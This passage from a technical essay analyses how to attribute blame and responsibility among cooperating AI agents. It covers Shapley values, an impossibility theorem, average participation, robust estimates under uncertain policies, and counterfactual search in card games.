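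$$Y_{\text{all}} - Y_0 = (Y_{\text{agents}} - Y_0) + (Y_{\text{all}} - Y_{\text{agents}}).$$

The first bracket is the part that passes through the agents' later actions, and the second is the part that passes through the environment. The equation holds by simple algebra, so the choice of the halfway case is what matters.

One could also use the opposite halfway case, in which the action changes and all later actions stay as they were. Triantafyllou and colleagues observe that the environment's effect measured in that way does not generally add up with the first bracket to the total. The two junctions show why, in the version where the last chance term is 0.07:

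| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Driver's wait | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| release | extend | too long | actual run |
| release | standard | too long | only agent 2's later action responds |
| hold | extend | acceptable | only agent 1's action changes |
| hold | standard | too long | everything responds |

The total effect of holding the cars is zero, because the driver waits too long in both the first row and the last. The published formula goes through the second row and gives no effect by either route. Going through the third row instead would show that holding the cars solved the problem and that agent 2's return to the standard timing undid the solution. An operator would want to know this. Triantafyllou and colleagues do not discuss such cases, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either order, so a careful investigator would compute both.

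The Shapley value can divide the part of the effect that passes through agents among them. The calculation uses the change in the outcome when only some agents respond and the rest repeat their actual actions, measured for every subset of agents. By Young's theorem, the Shapley value is again the only method with the desired properties.

For the part that passes through the environment, the method scores each later state in proportion to how much learning the chance events at that step would reduce uncertainty about that part. These scores show where the outcome depended on chance, not how strongly each state influenced it. If nothing was left to chance, every state scores zero.

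In one simulated case, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI recommends a treatment in each round, and the clinician can override it. The treatment fails, but it would have had an estimated 0.82 probability of success if the clinician had rejected the AI's advice at step 10 and given drugs to raise the blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. Of this 0.82, 0.374 passes through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, more of it through the AI's, and 0.446 passes through the patient's condition. Almost all the uncertainty about the 0.446 concerns the patient's state at step 13.

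Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using such figures to refine blame. The clinician could be expected to foresee the treatment's effect on the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI would respond. On that view, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision. The other 26.5% passes through the AI's later recommendations, and the proposal does not assign it to anyone.

Their larger test used 600 failed treatments and 8,728 alternative actions, each with an effect of at least 0.8. When they measured the clinician's and the AI's effects separately, the sum differed from the combined effect by up to 95%, whereas the sum of the Shapley shares always equaled it. The clinician's share shrank as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. These results depend on an assumption about how the chance terms work, but five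 other versions of it gave similar patterns.

In a second environment, a planner built on a language model told two actors what to collect and where to deliver it. In the original run, both actors collected pink objects. The test forced the second actor to take a green one, and the planner then sent it to the green delivery point. In one sampled version of the altered run, the team's total reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0, because the smaller penalty for the crossing outweighed the green object's lower value. The method attributed all of the agents' part of the effect to the second actor and none to the planner, because the planner's instructions cannot move anything by themselves.

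Triantafyllou and colleagues then changed the planner's instruction instead, so that the planner told the second actor to take the green object. The total effect was the same, and the method attributed all of it to the second actor's response. This accurately describes the route the effect took, but it would be a badly misleading measure of responsibility, because a planner that gave a disastrous order would score zero and the program that carried it out would receive the full amount.

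## Better performance and lower blame: a conflict with efficiency

The Shapley value divides a team's whole shortfall and treats interchangeable agents alike, but it can raise an agent's blame score for a change that helps the team. Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed performance monotonicity to rule this out. Keep the other agents' policies $\pi_{-i}$ fixed and compare two policies for agent $i$, with the scores $\beta_i$ and $\beta'_i$. A method has the property if, in every process,

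$$J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \le J(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{implies} \quad \beta_i \ge \beta'_i.$$

If an agent switches to a policy under which the team performs as well or better, its own blame score never rises. The other agents' scores may rise or fall.

The case for the property is mainly about incentives. If a developer's fee depends on a program's blame score, the developer has a reason to hold back any improvement that would raise the score. An operator who uses the scores to check repairs could undo a repair because the program's score went up. The guarantee for single outcomes is meant to prevent a similar perverse result, in which an agent lowers its degree of responsibility by being ready to make more mistakes.

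### A helpful change that raises the score

Suppose agent 1 controls an upstream junction and can time its lights independently (X) or in step with the downstream junction (Y). Agent 2 controls the downstream junction and can keep all the traffic on the main road (L) or divert some of it down a side street (R). R brings a modest return whatever agent 1 does, while L works very well but only if agent 1 chooses Y.

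| Team's return | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays X | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays Y | 10 | 2 |

Agent 1 plays X throughout. Agent 2 switches from L to R, which raises the team's return from 0 to 2. The next table shows the Shapley scores before and after the switch.

| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Current return | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1 could recover alone | 10 − 0 = 10 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
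| Agent 2 could recover alone | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Both could recover together | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Agent 2 adds if it joins first | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 adds if it joins second | 10 − 10 = 0 | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| Agent 2's Shapley score | 1 | 4 |
| Agent 1's Shapley score | 9 | 4 |

Agent 2's score rises from 1 to 4 because of the case where it joins second. Before the switch, agent 1 could have recovered the whole shortfall without agent 2. Afterwards, it can recover nothing alone, so agent 2's cooperation is worth 8.

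The problem also arises when agent 2 changes its behavior gradually. If it plays R with probability $p$, the team's return is $2p$ and agent 2's blame score is $1 + 3p$, so every small improvement in the return also raises its blame. Giving agent 2 a share of the team's return would not fix this. Even if it received the entire return minus its blame score, it would end up with −1 under L and −2 under R.

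### Whether the higher score is deserved

One defense of the Shapley value here is that L is agent 2's part of the best plan. While agent 2 plays L, an operator can reach the return of 10 by repairing agent 1 alone. Once agent 2 plays R, the same repair achieves nothing, and the operator has to change both programs. Agent 2's higher score reflects that it has ruled out the best outcome.

Performance monotonicity also requires an agent's score to be the same under two policies that give the same return, which strengthens the defence. Suppose agent 2 has a third action, Z, which brings a return of 0 whatever agent 1 does. L and Z give the same return when agent 1 plays X, so the property requires equal scores for them, although agent 1 could get a return of 10 by switching actions under L but not under Z. The Shapley value gives agent 2 a score of 1 for L and 6 for Z.

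Rewarding the switch to R can also leave the team stuck at a return of 2. Once the agents have chosen X and R, neither can improve the return by changing its action alone, and agent 2 would lower it by going back to L. Agents that respond only to their own scores may therefore never reach the return of 10.

But agent 2 could not make agent 1 play Y. It could choose between returns of 0 and 2, and it chose 2. The Shapley value also reduces agent 1's score from 9 to 4, although agent 1 only benefited from agent 2's workaround. That is hard to justify if the scores determine penalties. An operator planning repairs needs to know that both programs must now change, but can see this from what each group of agents could recover, without blaming agent 2. The defence is strongest when agent 1 is about to be repaired, because its present policy is then a poor guide to what agent 2 should do.

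### The impossibility result

A different formula cannot remove the conflict. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method has efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. Their proof uses a game with one decision, in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2:

| Team's return | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
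| Agent 1 plays 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

1. Both agents play 0, so the shortfall is 2. Either agent could recover all of it alone, which makes them interchangeable. By symmetry and efficiency, each has a score of 1.
2. Agent 1 switches to 1, and the return rises to 0.9. By performance monotonicity, agent 1's score must now be at most 1.
3. The remaining shortfall is 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer affect the return unless agent 1 changes too, and agent 1 could recover the full 1.1 alone. Agent 2 therefore adds nothing to any group, and invariance gives it a score of 0.
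4. By efficiency, agent 1's score has to be 1.1, which contradicts step 2.

The published proof uses symmetry, but the same game gives a contradiction without it. Agent 1's score would be 1.1 after the switch, so performance monotonicity requires it to be at least 1.1 before the switch. The agents have interchangeable roles in the game, so the same argument with agent 2 switching requires agent 2's original score to be at least 1.1 too. The two original scores would then add up to at least 2.2, but efficiency allows only 2.

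This changes what an operator gains by giving up each property:

- Without symmetry, the other three properties still conflict. Treating interchangeable agents differently would be unfair and would solve nothing.
- Without invariance, the operator can divide the shortfall equally. Every agent's score then falls whenever the team improves, but agents that could not have helped still pay. In step 3, agent 2 would be liable for 0.55.
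- Without performance monotonicity, the operator can use the Shapley value and accept that some agents will lose by helping. In this game, agent 1's score rises from 1 to 1.1.
- Without efficiency, the operator can use marginal contribution. Its total is 4 for a shortfall of 2 when both agents play 0, and in the traffic game it is 0 for a shortfall of 8 once agent 2 plays R.

Dividing marginal contribution by the number of agents would stop it from assigning too much total blame and would preserve performance monotonicity. However, it would still assign no blame when the agents can improve performance only together.

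### Average participation

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. It takes every non-empty group of agents, divides what the group could recover equally among its pivotal members, and averages over all the groups. An agent is pivotal if it could add something to at least one group. With $c_i = 1$ for a pivotal agent and $c_i = 0$ for any other, the score is

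$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^n - 1} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{c_i}{1 + \sum_{j \in S} c_j}\, \Delta_{S \cup \{i\}}.$$

The traffic game has three groups, and both agents are always pivotal. When agent 2 plays L, it could recover 2 alone, and its half of what the two agents could recover together is 5, so its score is $(2 + 5)/3 = 7/3$. After it switches to R, these amounts are 0 and 4, so its score falls to $4/3$.

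The formula works because it counts only groups that include the agent. Such a group could choose the agent's policy, so the best return it could reach does not depend on the agent's current policy. If the agent improves the team's return by $g$, the amount each of these groups could still recover falls by exactly $g$. The Shapley value also subtracts what groups without the agent could recover, and the agent's policy can change that amount by much more than $g$. In the traffic game, the amount agent 1 could recover alone fell by 10 when the team's return rose by 2.

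Average participation has symmetry, invariance and validity. In place of the properties it lacks, it has weaker ones:

- Average efficiency: the scores add up to the average amount that a non-empty group could recover. This total is $22/3$ while agent 2 plays L and $8/3$ after it switches to R, compared with shortfalls of 10 and 8.
- Performance monotonicity for a fixed set of pivotal agents: an agent's score does not rise when it improves the team's return, provided that the same agents are pivotal before and after.
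- Participation monotonicity: if two teams have the same pivotal agents, and every group containing a given agent could recover at least as much in one team as in the other, then the agent's score is at least as high there.
- Relative participation monotonicity: compare two agents that are both pivotal, or both not, when the amounts that groups could recover change. If the amounts for groups with one agent rise by at least as much as those for the same groups with the other agent instead, the first agent's score rises by at least as much too.

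Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that average participation is the only method with average efficiency, symmetry, invariance and the two participation properties. The proof starts from a team in which symmetry forces all the pivotal agents to have equal scores. It then goes through groups of these agents one at a time, adjusting how much each group can recover. At each step, participation monotonicity keeps the scores of pivotal agents outside the group unchanged, and relative participation monotonicity requires the scores inside it to change by the same amount. Average efficiency fixes that amount, so only one set of scores is possible.

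The theorem gives less reason to use its formula than the corresponding theorem gives to use the Shapley value. Few people would ask for relative participation monotonicity before seeing the formula, because this condition nearly requires the formula's equal division.

### When the set of pivotal agents changes

When the condition about pivotal agents fails, average participation can penalize an agent for a change that helps the team. If every 0.9 in the game from the impossibility proof is replaced with 0.1, each agent has a score of 1 when both play 0. If agent 1 switches to 1, the team gains 0.1, but agent 2 stops being pivotal, so agent 1 no longer shares the joint amount. Agent 1's score rises to $(1.9 + 1.9)/3 \approx 1.27$. In this game, its score rises whenever the switch improves the return by less than 0.5.

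Triantafyllou and colleagues state that their method has only the weaker form of performance monotonicity. They do not discuss the further difficulty that an agent counts as fully pivotal however little it could add. Suppose agent 1 could recover 10 alone and agent 2 could recover nothing alone. If together they could also recover exactly 10, agent 2 has a score of 0. If they could recover 10.01, agent 2 becomes pivotal and its score jumps to about 1.67, whereas the Shapley value would give it 0.005.

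An agent could thus receive substantial blame for a potential contribution close to zero. When an investigator estimates returns from simulations, a rounding error could make an agent pivotal. The investigator would need to set a minimum contribution for an agent to count, and the scores of agents near that minimum would depend heavily on where it is set.

### What under-blaming loses

Average participation assigns very little when a repair needs many agents. In the example of four identical programs, where at least $m$ must change to recover the shortfall $D$, the total is the proportion of the 15 groups with at least $m$ members:

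| | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=3$ | $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total under average participation | $\tfrac{15}{15}D$ | $\tfrac{11}{15}D$ | $\tfrac{5}{15}D$ | $\tfrac{1}{15}D$ |

The agents in the published simulation had unequal weights, so fewer groups could reach the higher thresholds. Its settings imply that the total blame assigned falls from 15/15 of the shortfall to 5/15, 2/15 and then 1/15 as the threshold rises. The decline is steeper in larger teams. If ten agents all had to change together, average participation would assign only 1/1023 of the shortfall.

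Within a single team, an operator can still start with the agent that has the highest score, because low totals do not remove the ranking. But an operator who compares teams could overlook the failures that no single agent can fix. Four programs that must all change score $D/60$ each, so their team would look almost harmless next to one where a single program could recover a much smaller loss.

Low scores also mean low penalties, and Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that reduced penalties can encourage bad behaviour. How serious this is depends on whether an agent can improve the team alone. If every agent is pivotal before and after the change, an agent that improves the team's return by $g$ lowers its own score by exactly $g/n$. Dividing the whole shortfall equally would give it the same incentive, so the missing blame does not weaken its motive in this case. (Marginal contribution would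 lower its score by the full $g$.)

The loss of incentive is much greater for joint repairs. Suppose four different companies own the programs and pay fines equal to their programs' scores, and the repair requires changing all four programs. The companies would save $D/15$ in total by cooperating. If the work costs them $D/10$, they will prefer to pay the fines, even though the repair is worth ten times its cost.

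Scaling the scores up until they add to the shortfall brings the original problem back. In the traffic game, agent 2's scaled score would be about 3.18 under L and 4 under R, so the score would again rise when agent 2 helps. Multiplying every score by the same constant would preserve the incentives, but with any constant above 1, the four programs' scores would add up to more than $D$ when $m=1$.

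### An agent that can override its partner

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the incentives in a simulated grid of 64 cells. One agent moves a single actor towards a goal worth 1. Most cells carry a penalty of 0.01, some 0.02, and dangerous ones 0.5. A second agent can override any move with the one an optimal policy would choose, for a penalty of 0.05. The setup resembles a driver supervising an autopilot.

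The moving agent follows an optimal policy with probability 0.4. Otherwise, it uses a personal policy that sometimes treats the costly and dangerous cells as ordinary ones. The overriding agent knows this personal policy but may be wrong about the probability. It chooses when to intervene by maximizing the team's expected return under its own estimate of that probability. The experiment varied this estimate from 0 to 1.

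An overriding agent that correctly estimates 0.4 responds to its partner as well as it can. Under a method with performance monotonicity, its score should therefore be lowest there. Triantafyllou and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Least blame for the overriding agent when its model is correct |
|---|---|
| Average participation | yes |
| Marginal contribution | yes |
| Max-efficient rationality | yes |
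| Shapley value | no |
| Banzhaf index | no |

Two of these rows add little information. The Banzhaf index equals the Shapley value when there are only two agents. For max-efficient rationality, the experiment used the solution that gave the overriding agent the most blame, which matched marginal contribution. Another way of choosing among solutions could have changed the scores.

The Shapley formula suggests why it fails. With two agents, the overriding agent's blame is half the sum of two losses. The first is the performance it could still recover with its actual partner, which is zero when its model is correct. The second is how much its interventions would reduce the team's performance if the partner were perfect. An agent that trusts its partner more will intervene less and so reduce the second loss. The Shapley value could therefore reward a supervisor for trusting its partner more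 than the partner's record justifies, which is a dangerous incentive if the supervisor is there to prevent accidents.

The experiment is small, with one layout and one kind of partner. A single failure is enough to show that a method lacks performance monotonicity, but success in one setting is only weak evidence that a method has it. A general proof shows that marginal contribution has this property. Average participation is guaranteed to have it only when the set of pivotal agents is fixed, and the modified game above shows that it can fail without that condition.

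### Credit in the training of language models

Recent proposals for training and managing teams of language models use similar formulas to assign credit. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose training each model on its Shapley share of the score from a successful run. They call this division fair because it satisfies symmetry, efficiency and the "dummy" property, which corresponds to invariance. Their proposal is theoretical, and they leave testing it to future work.

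The impossibility result does not apply directly, because Yang and colleagues calculate a group's value differently. The agents in the group act as they normally do, a fixed baseline, such as an older model, replaces the others, and no agent switches to a best response. But an agent can still lose credit by helping its actual team. Suppose agent 2 changes its policy, which raises the team's score from 0.1 to 0.3. With the baseline in place of agent 1, the same change would lower the score from 1 to 0.3. The score is 0 whenever the baseline replaces agent 2. Agent 2's Shapley credit then falls from $(1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$ to $(0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.30$, so training would discourage the helpful change.

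Such a fall could also affect how often an agent gets work, how much computing power it receives and whether it is judged to be free-riding. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes using Shapley credit to decide all three.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) also starts from the Shapley value, but replaces it with a simpler calculation because comparing all the groups would take too long. A worker agent's credit is the team's score minus the score with that agent masked out. If the agent's own policy does not affect the masked score, its credit rises exactly when the team's score does, so the measure provides the incentive that performance monotonicity requires. But it again violates efficiency. If two agents each find the same bug and either report would have been enough, masking either agent leaves the score unchanged, so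 both receive zero credit for a successful run.

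## Attribution with unknown policies, unknown chance events and limited computation

So far, the investigator has known every agent's policy and the value of every chance term, and has had time to examine every combination of actions. An operator with a year of traffic logs usually has to estimate the policies from what the programs did and infer the chance events from indirect traces, and may have to stop the search early. Each shortcut introduces errors, and the choice of method affects whether those errors harm an accused agent or leave part of the failure unexplained.

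### Unknown policies

Triantafyllou and colleagues represent incomplete knowledge by a set of plausible policies. For each state, the set contains every distribution over actions that the data allow, such as those within a confidence interval. Let $\beta_i$ be the blame score that agent $i$ would receive if the investigator knew the policies, and $\hat\beta_i$ the estimated score. An estimate has Blackstone consistency if, in every case,

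$$\hat\beta_i \le \beta_i \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

The investigator's uncertainty about the policies does not increase any agent's blame. This property is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

The traffic game from the previous section shows how hard this is. If agent 1 always chooses X and agent 2 chooses R with probability $p$, the team's return is $2p$ and the Shapley scores are $9 - 5p$ and $1 + 3p$. Suppose the true $p$ is 0.5, but the estimate from the logs is 0.6, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 0.8.

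| Method | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 6.5 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Point estimate | 6.0 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Valid estimate | 5.0 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| Lowest plausible score for each agent | 5.0 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Simplified lowest score | 5.0 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

The point estimate treats 0.6 as the truth, so agent 2 pays for an accident of sampling.

The valid estimate uses the plausible policies with the highest return, here $p = 0.8$. The true policies are also in the plausible set and cannot have a higher return, so the total never exceeds the real shortfall. But agent 2 is worse off than under the point estimate. Its Shapley score rises when it helps the team, so assuming the highest team return is the least favourable assumption for agent 2.

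The fourth row is Blackstone-consistent because it shows the lowest plausible score for each agent separately. For agent 1's score, $p$ is set to 0.8, and for agent 2's, to 0.4. These values cannot both be true, and using the lowest score for each agent leaves 1.8 of the 9 units of lost performance unassigned.

Finding these minima exactly is difficult in larger problems, so Triantafyllou and colleagues use a simpler calculation in their experiments. For each group that an agent could join, they take the lowest plausible return with the agent and subtract the highest plausible return without it. This can only lower the scores further, as it does for agent 2 in the last row.

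### What the protection costs

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the three approaches on the grid with the overriding agent and on a graph with two levels. At each step in the graph, four agents earn 1 point if they split evenly between the levels and lose 1 otherwise. In most states, they make the move that keeps or restores the balance with probabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The researchers distorted the estimated policies by up to a set amount and repeated each test with ten random seeds.

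The point estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the distortion. The valid estimate never assigned too much blame in total but could still give an individual agent too much. The Blackstone-consistent scores never gave any agent too much, but their total fell as the distortion grew. They took about 92 seconds to compute on the graph, compared with 4 for the valid estimate and 2 for the point estimate.

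The plausible sets in these tests always contained the true policies. A set built from real logs might not, so the protection holds only with the probability attached to the confidence interval.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also compared Blackstone-consistent versions of the other blame methods. Average participation stayed closest to its own exact scores, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even at fairly small distortions. Marginal contribution subtracts the best plausible current return from the worst plausible improved return, and this difference soon falls to zero as the distortion grows.

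Judging methods by how close they stay to the exact scores favours those that assign little blame to begin with. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a method that blames nobody is perfectly robust. In the traffic game, the simplified calculation lowers the total blame under average participation from 5 to 3.6, and under the Shapley value from 9 to 6.8. The drop for average participation is smaller in absolute terms but larger in proportion, at 28% compared with 24%. The total under marginal contribution falls by 60%.

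Developers may also benefit from keeping poor records, a problem that Triantafyllou and colleagues don't discuss. If all of agent 2's logs are missing, $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest plausible scores are then 4 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, which leaves four ninths of the shortfall unassigned. Agent 1 gains the most, even though the investigator knows its policy perfectly. An operator who adopts Blackstone consistency would therefore need a separate penalty for missing logs.

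### The same probabilities, different causes

Unlike blame scores, degrees of responsibility depend on the chance events of a particular run. Structural causal models with the same transition probabilities can imply different counterfactual outcomes, as in the example of the two junctions.

Oberst and Sontag show this in a numerical example with four outcomes. To apply it to responsibility, suppose a program sends a parcel by route A or route B, and the failure under investigation is that the parcel does not arrive intact. A chance term $U$, equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, determines the outcome. The two models differ only in the order in which they assign values of $U$ to "lost" and "late".

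| Parcel | Probability on A | Probability on B | Model 1, values of $U$ on A | Model 1, values of $U$ on B | Model 2, values of $U$ on A | Model 2, values of $U$ on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on time | 0.25 | 0 | 0–0.25 | none | 0–0.25 | none |
| damaged | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0–0.25 |
| lost | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.7–1 | 0.75–1 |
| late but intact | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.25–0.75 |

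The program chose route A and the parcel was damaged, so $U$ was between 0.25 and 0.5 in both models. In model 1, the parcel would have been lost on route B for every such value. The choice of route therefore made no difference to whether it arrived intact, so the program's degree of responsibility is 0. In model 2, the parcel would have arrived late but intact on route B, so the choice was a but-for cause and the degree is 1.

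More delivery data would not show which model is right, because both predict the same frequencies on each route. An investigator who picks the wrong model will either blame the program for damage it could not have avoided or miss its mistake.

### The Gumbel-max assumption

Oberst and Sontag rule out some of these models with a condition called counterfactual stability. Let $p_j$ be the probability of outcome $j$ under the actual action and $p'_j$ its probability under the alternative. If outcome $i$ occurred, the alternative action could have led to a different outcome $j$ only if

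$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

Switching to route B leaves the probability of damage unchanged, so the ratio for damage is 1. The ratio is 0.83 for loss and 2.5 for lateness. A damaged parcel could therefore have been late on route B, but not lost, which excludes model 1.

Even with stability, the probability that route B would have saved the parcel could still be anything from 0 to 1. Model 2 satisfies stability, but so does a model in which every parcel damaged on route A would also have been damaged on route B.

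The Gumbel-max model is one stable model. It scores each possible outcome by adding the logarithm of its probability to a random draw from the Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. The outcome with the highest score occurs. To find what would have happened under another action, the investigator infers the draws from the actual outcome, keeps them and substitutes the new probabilities. For the parcel, the probability of damage on route B is $1/(1 + 0.5 - 0.2) \approx 0.77$, where 0.5 and 0.2 are the probabilities of lateness on the two routes. The probability that route A was a cause is therefore about 0.23.

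With only two outcomes, it is enough to make a simpler assumption called monotonicity, which means that switching to an action with a higher success rate never turns a success into a failure. Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies monotonicity in this case. If the operator's records show only whether each parcel arrived intact, the success rates are 0.45 on route A and 0.5 on route B. The probability that route B would have saved a parcel that failed on route A is then $0.05/0.55 \approx 0.09$. So the amount of detail in the records also affects how responsible the program appears to be.

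Oberst and Sontag state that no data can test these assumptions. Triantafyllou and colleagues, who used the Gumbel-max model in their card games, acknowledge that the choice of model can strongly affect which actions count as causes.

Later critics also object to the model's results. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a three-state process that moved from state 0 to state 1, and considers where it would have gone from a different starting point. States 0 and 2 were both possible next states that did not occur, so the observation gives no reason to favour either. The paper argues that their probabilities should therefore be the same as on a fresh run. The Gumbel-max model, however, raises the probability of state 2 and lowers that of state 0.

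### Bounds instead of a single model

An investigator can instead calculate the highest and lowest answers that any acceptable model would give. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) derives such bounds for processes with a single decision-maker. The bounds also allow for errors in transition probabilities estimated from data.

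If every model consistent with the probabilities is allowed, the bounds are often too wide to be useful, as they are for the parcel. Lally and colleagues narrow them by assuming stability and a condition they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under counterfactual monotonicity, observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and outcomes that were possible but did not occur cannot become more likely. Lateness has a probability of 0.5 on route B, so the probability that route B would have prevented the delay is at most 0.5, though the lower bound is still 0.

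An operator could reasonably use the upper bound to decide which programs to inspect, but should use the lower bound to decide on penalties. In this case, that would mean inspecting the program but not penalizing it.

Lally and colleagues give formulas for the bounds, which avoids the impractical task of listing all the models. Each value of the chance term must specify the next state for every combination of state and action, and with only four states and two actions there are $4^8 = 65{,}536$ ways to do this. Their method finds the smallest set of changed actions that would have achieved a required expected return under every acceptable model. In their example, a different dose of a drug prevents a bad outcome under the best estimate of the probabilities. However, the data also support models in which the patient would have deteriorated anyway, so changing the dose is not a robust intervention.

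Applying this caution to a team would not necessarily protect each agent in it. Suppose changing the parcel's route would have been enough in the true model, but certainty across all models also requires stronger packaging. The smallest robust change would then include the packing program, even though its action was not part of a cause. A protection like Blackstone consistency would instead take the lowest degree of responsibility for each agent separately, which would often be zero in cases like the parcel's.

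### Searching for causes

Even with a known model and known chance terms, finding every cause can take too long. Testing one set of changed actions takes one run of the model, but there are many sets to test. If two agents take 12 actions between them and each action has five alternatives, there are 338,585 ways to change up to four actions and about 2.2 billion ways to change any number. An investigator who finds a set that changes the outcome also has to check that no smaller set would change it. Triantafyllou and Radanovic describe the exact problem as intractable, based on earlier results in complexity theory.

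Their method, RA-MCTS, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that explores promising branches more often than others. Each path through the tree builds up a set of changes:

1. Choose a time step.
2. Choose an agent.
3. Choose an action other than the one the agent would take anyway, given the changes made so far.
4. Stop and test the set, or go on to the next change.

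An ordinary game tree branches at every move, including the moves that the investigator leaves alone. This one branches only where something changes.

Once a set of changes avoids the failure, the method stops exploring sets that add more actions to it. It also skips sets that differ only in the alternative chosen for the last action. This saves time without affecting the Chockler–Halpern degree, because that degree depends on which actions are in the cause and contingency. But it discards alternatives that ACCS, ACW and ACW-I would count, so an investigator would have to change the search to use those rules.

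To decide where to search next, the method picks the branch $v$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q(v)}{N(v)} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(v)}}.$$

Here $Q(v)$ is the branch's total score, $N(v)$ the number of visits to it and $N$ the number of visits to its parent. The first term favours branches that have scored well, and the second favours rarely visited ones. In the experiments, half the score was the degree of responsibility that a set of changes implied for one agent, and the agents took turns being the one scored. The other half measured how much the changes improved the result, which helps the search before it has found a cause.

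The bodyguard and the assassin show why minimality is a problem for such a search. Suppose the search first tries putting the antidote in the wine, then makes the assassin poison the wine too, and the victim survives. Under the information-state definition, the bodyguard's action looks like a cause with the assassin's as the contingency, so the bodyguard provisionally gets a degree of 1/2 and the assassin 0. Later, the search finds that changing the assassin's action alone would have been enough, so the correct degrees are 0 for the bodyguard and 1 for the assassin.

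When this happens, RA-MCTS removes the larger set and subtracts its scores and visits from every branch above it, so that they no longer guide the search. But if the search runs out of time before it finds the smaller set, RA-MCTS still holds the bodyguard responsible instead of the assassin.

### Results in three card games

Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested RA-MCTS on TeamGoofspiel and on versions of Euchre and Spades, two games in which players take turns playing a card and the best card wins the round. For each game size, they searched 50 games that the agents had failed to win, ten times each. They again limited a cause and its contingency to four actions in total.

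With known chance terms, the method found the correct degrees in every run for all the games small enough to check exhaustively. In the ten-card games, it needed at most 420,000 steps of simulated play for Euchre and 350,000 for Spades. An exhaustive search of a single game could take more than 10 billion steps for Euchre and 6.2 billion for Spades.

These figures show when the method found the right answer. Triantafyllou and Radanovic could recognise that answer because they had already computed it. An investigator with a new failure would not know that the search had found the right answer.

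Part of the advantage comes from the tree itself. An unguided search of the same tree also beat a search of the ordinary game tree, and in one configuration it did about as well as RA-MCTS. RA-MCTS did better in most other configurations, and in one case it needed almost five times fewer steps.

For larger games, Triantafyllou and Radanovic made each agent deviate from its usual policy at five randomly chosen actions, and kept the games that the agents lost but would have won without these deviations. Searching only those actions gave lower bounds on the agents' degrees of responsibility. RA-MCTS reached these bounds in every run except in 13-card TeamGoofspiel, where it reached them in 96% of runs. This comparison can detect only estimates that are too low, so it would not show whether RA-MCTS assigned too much responsibility to an innocent agent.

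When the chance terms are unknown, the method draws ten possible contexts that fit the record, searches each one and averages the degrees of responsibility. In more than 75% of the runs, both agents' averages were within 0.25 of the true degrees. The results were best in TeamGoofspiel with nine cards, where both averages were within 0.15 of the true degrees in 86% of runs.

More search time would not have removed all the remaining errors. Even when the search ran long enough to find the correct degrees of responsibility in most of the sampled contexts, it often failed to recover the true degrees. Triantafyllou and Radanovic conclude that unlimited computation cannot help if the record contains too little information about the chance events. They suggest that knowledge of the domain might compensate for some of the missing evidence.

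In the parcel example, the true degree is 0 or 1, but the average degree under the Gumbel-max model approaches 0.23 as the number of samples grows, so taking more samples does not remove the error. Of every 13 programs with the same record, about three were a cause and ten were not, but all 13 receive 0.23.

The tests may also understate the errors an investigator would face, because the simulation and the inference both used the Gumbel-max model, and a real process might follow a different one.

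### Whether approximate methods remain fair

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that estimated blame scores approximately keep the properties of the exact method. Suppose that the differences between the agents' estimated and exact scores add up to at most $\epsilon$ for every process, set of policies and plausible set. If the exact method satisfies validity, efficiency, average efficiency, rationality, symmetry or invariance, the estimated scores satisfy the same property with an error of at most $\epsilon$. For the monotonicity properties, which compare an agent's scores in two situations, the error is at most $2\epsilon$ because each score may be off by up to $\epsilon$.

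An investigator cannot learn the size of $\epsilon$ from the theorem. In the traffic game, the simplified scores for average participation differ from the exact ones by 1.4 in total. With an $\epsilon$ of 1.4, an agent's score could rise by up to 2.8, almost a third of the shortfall, even if the agent improves the team's return. Such a loose guarantee would give a developer little reason to make small improvements.

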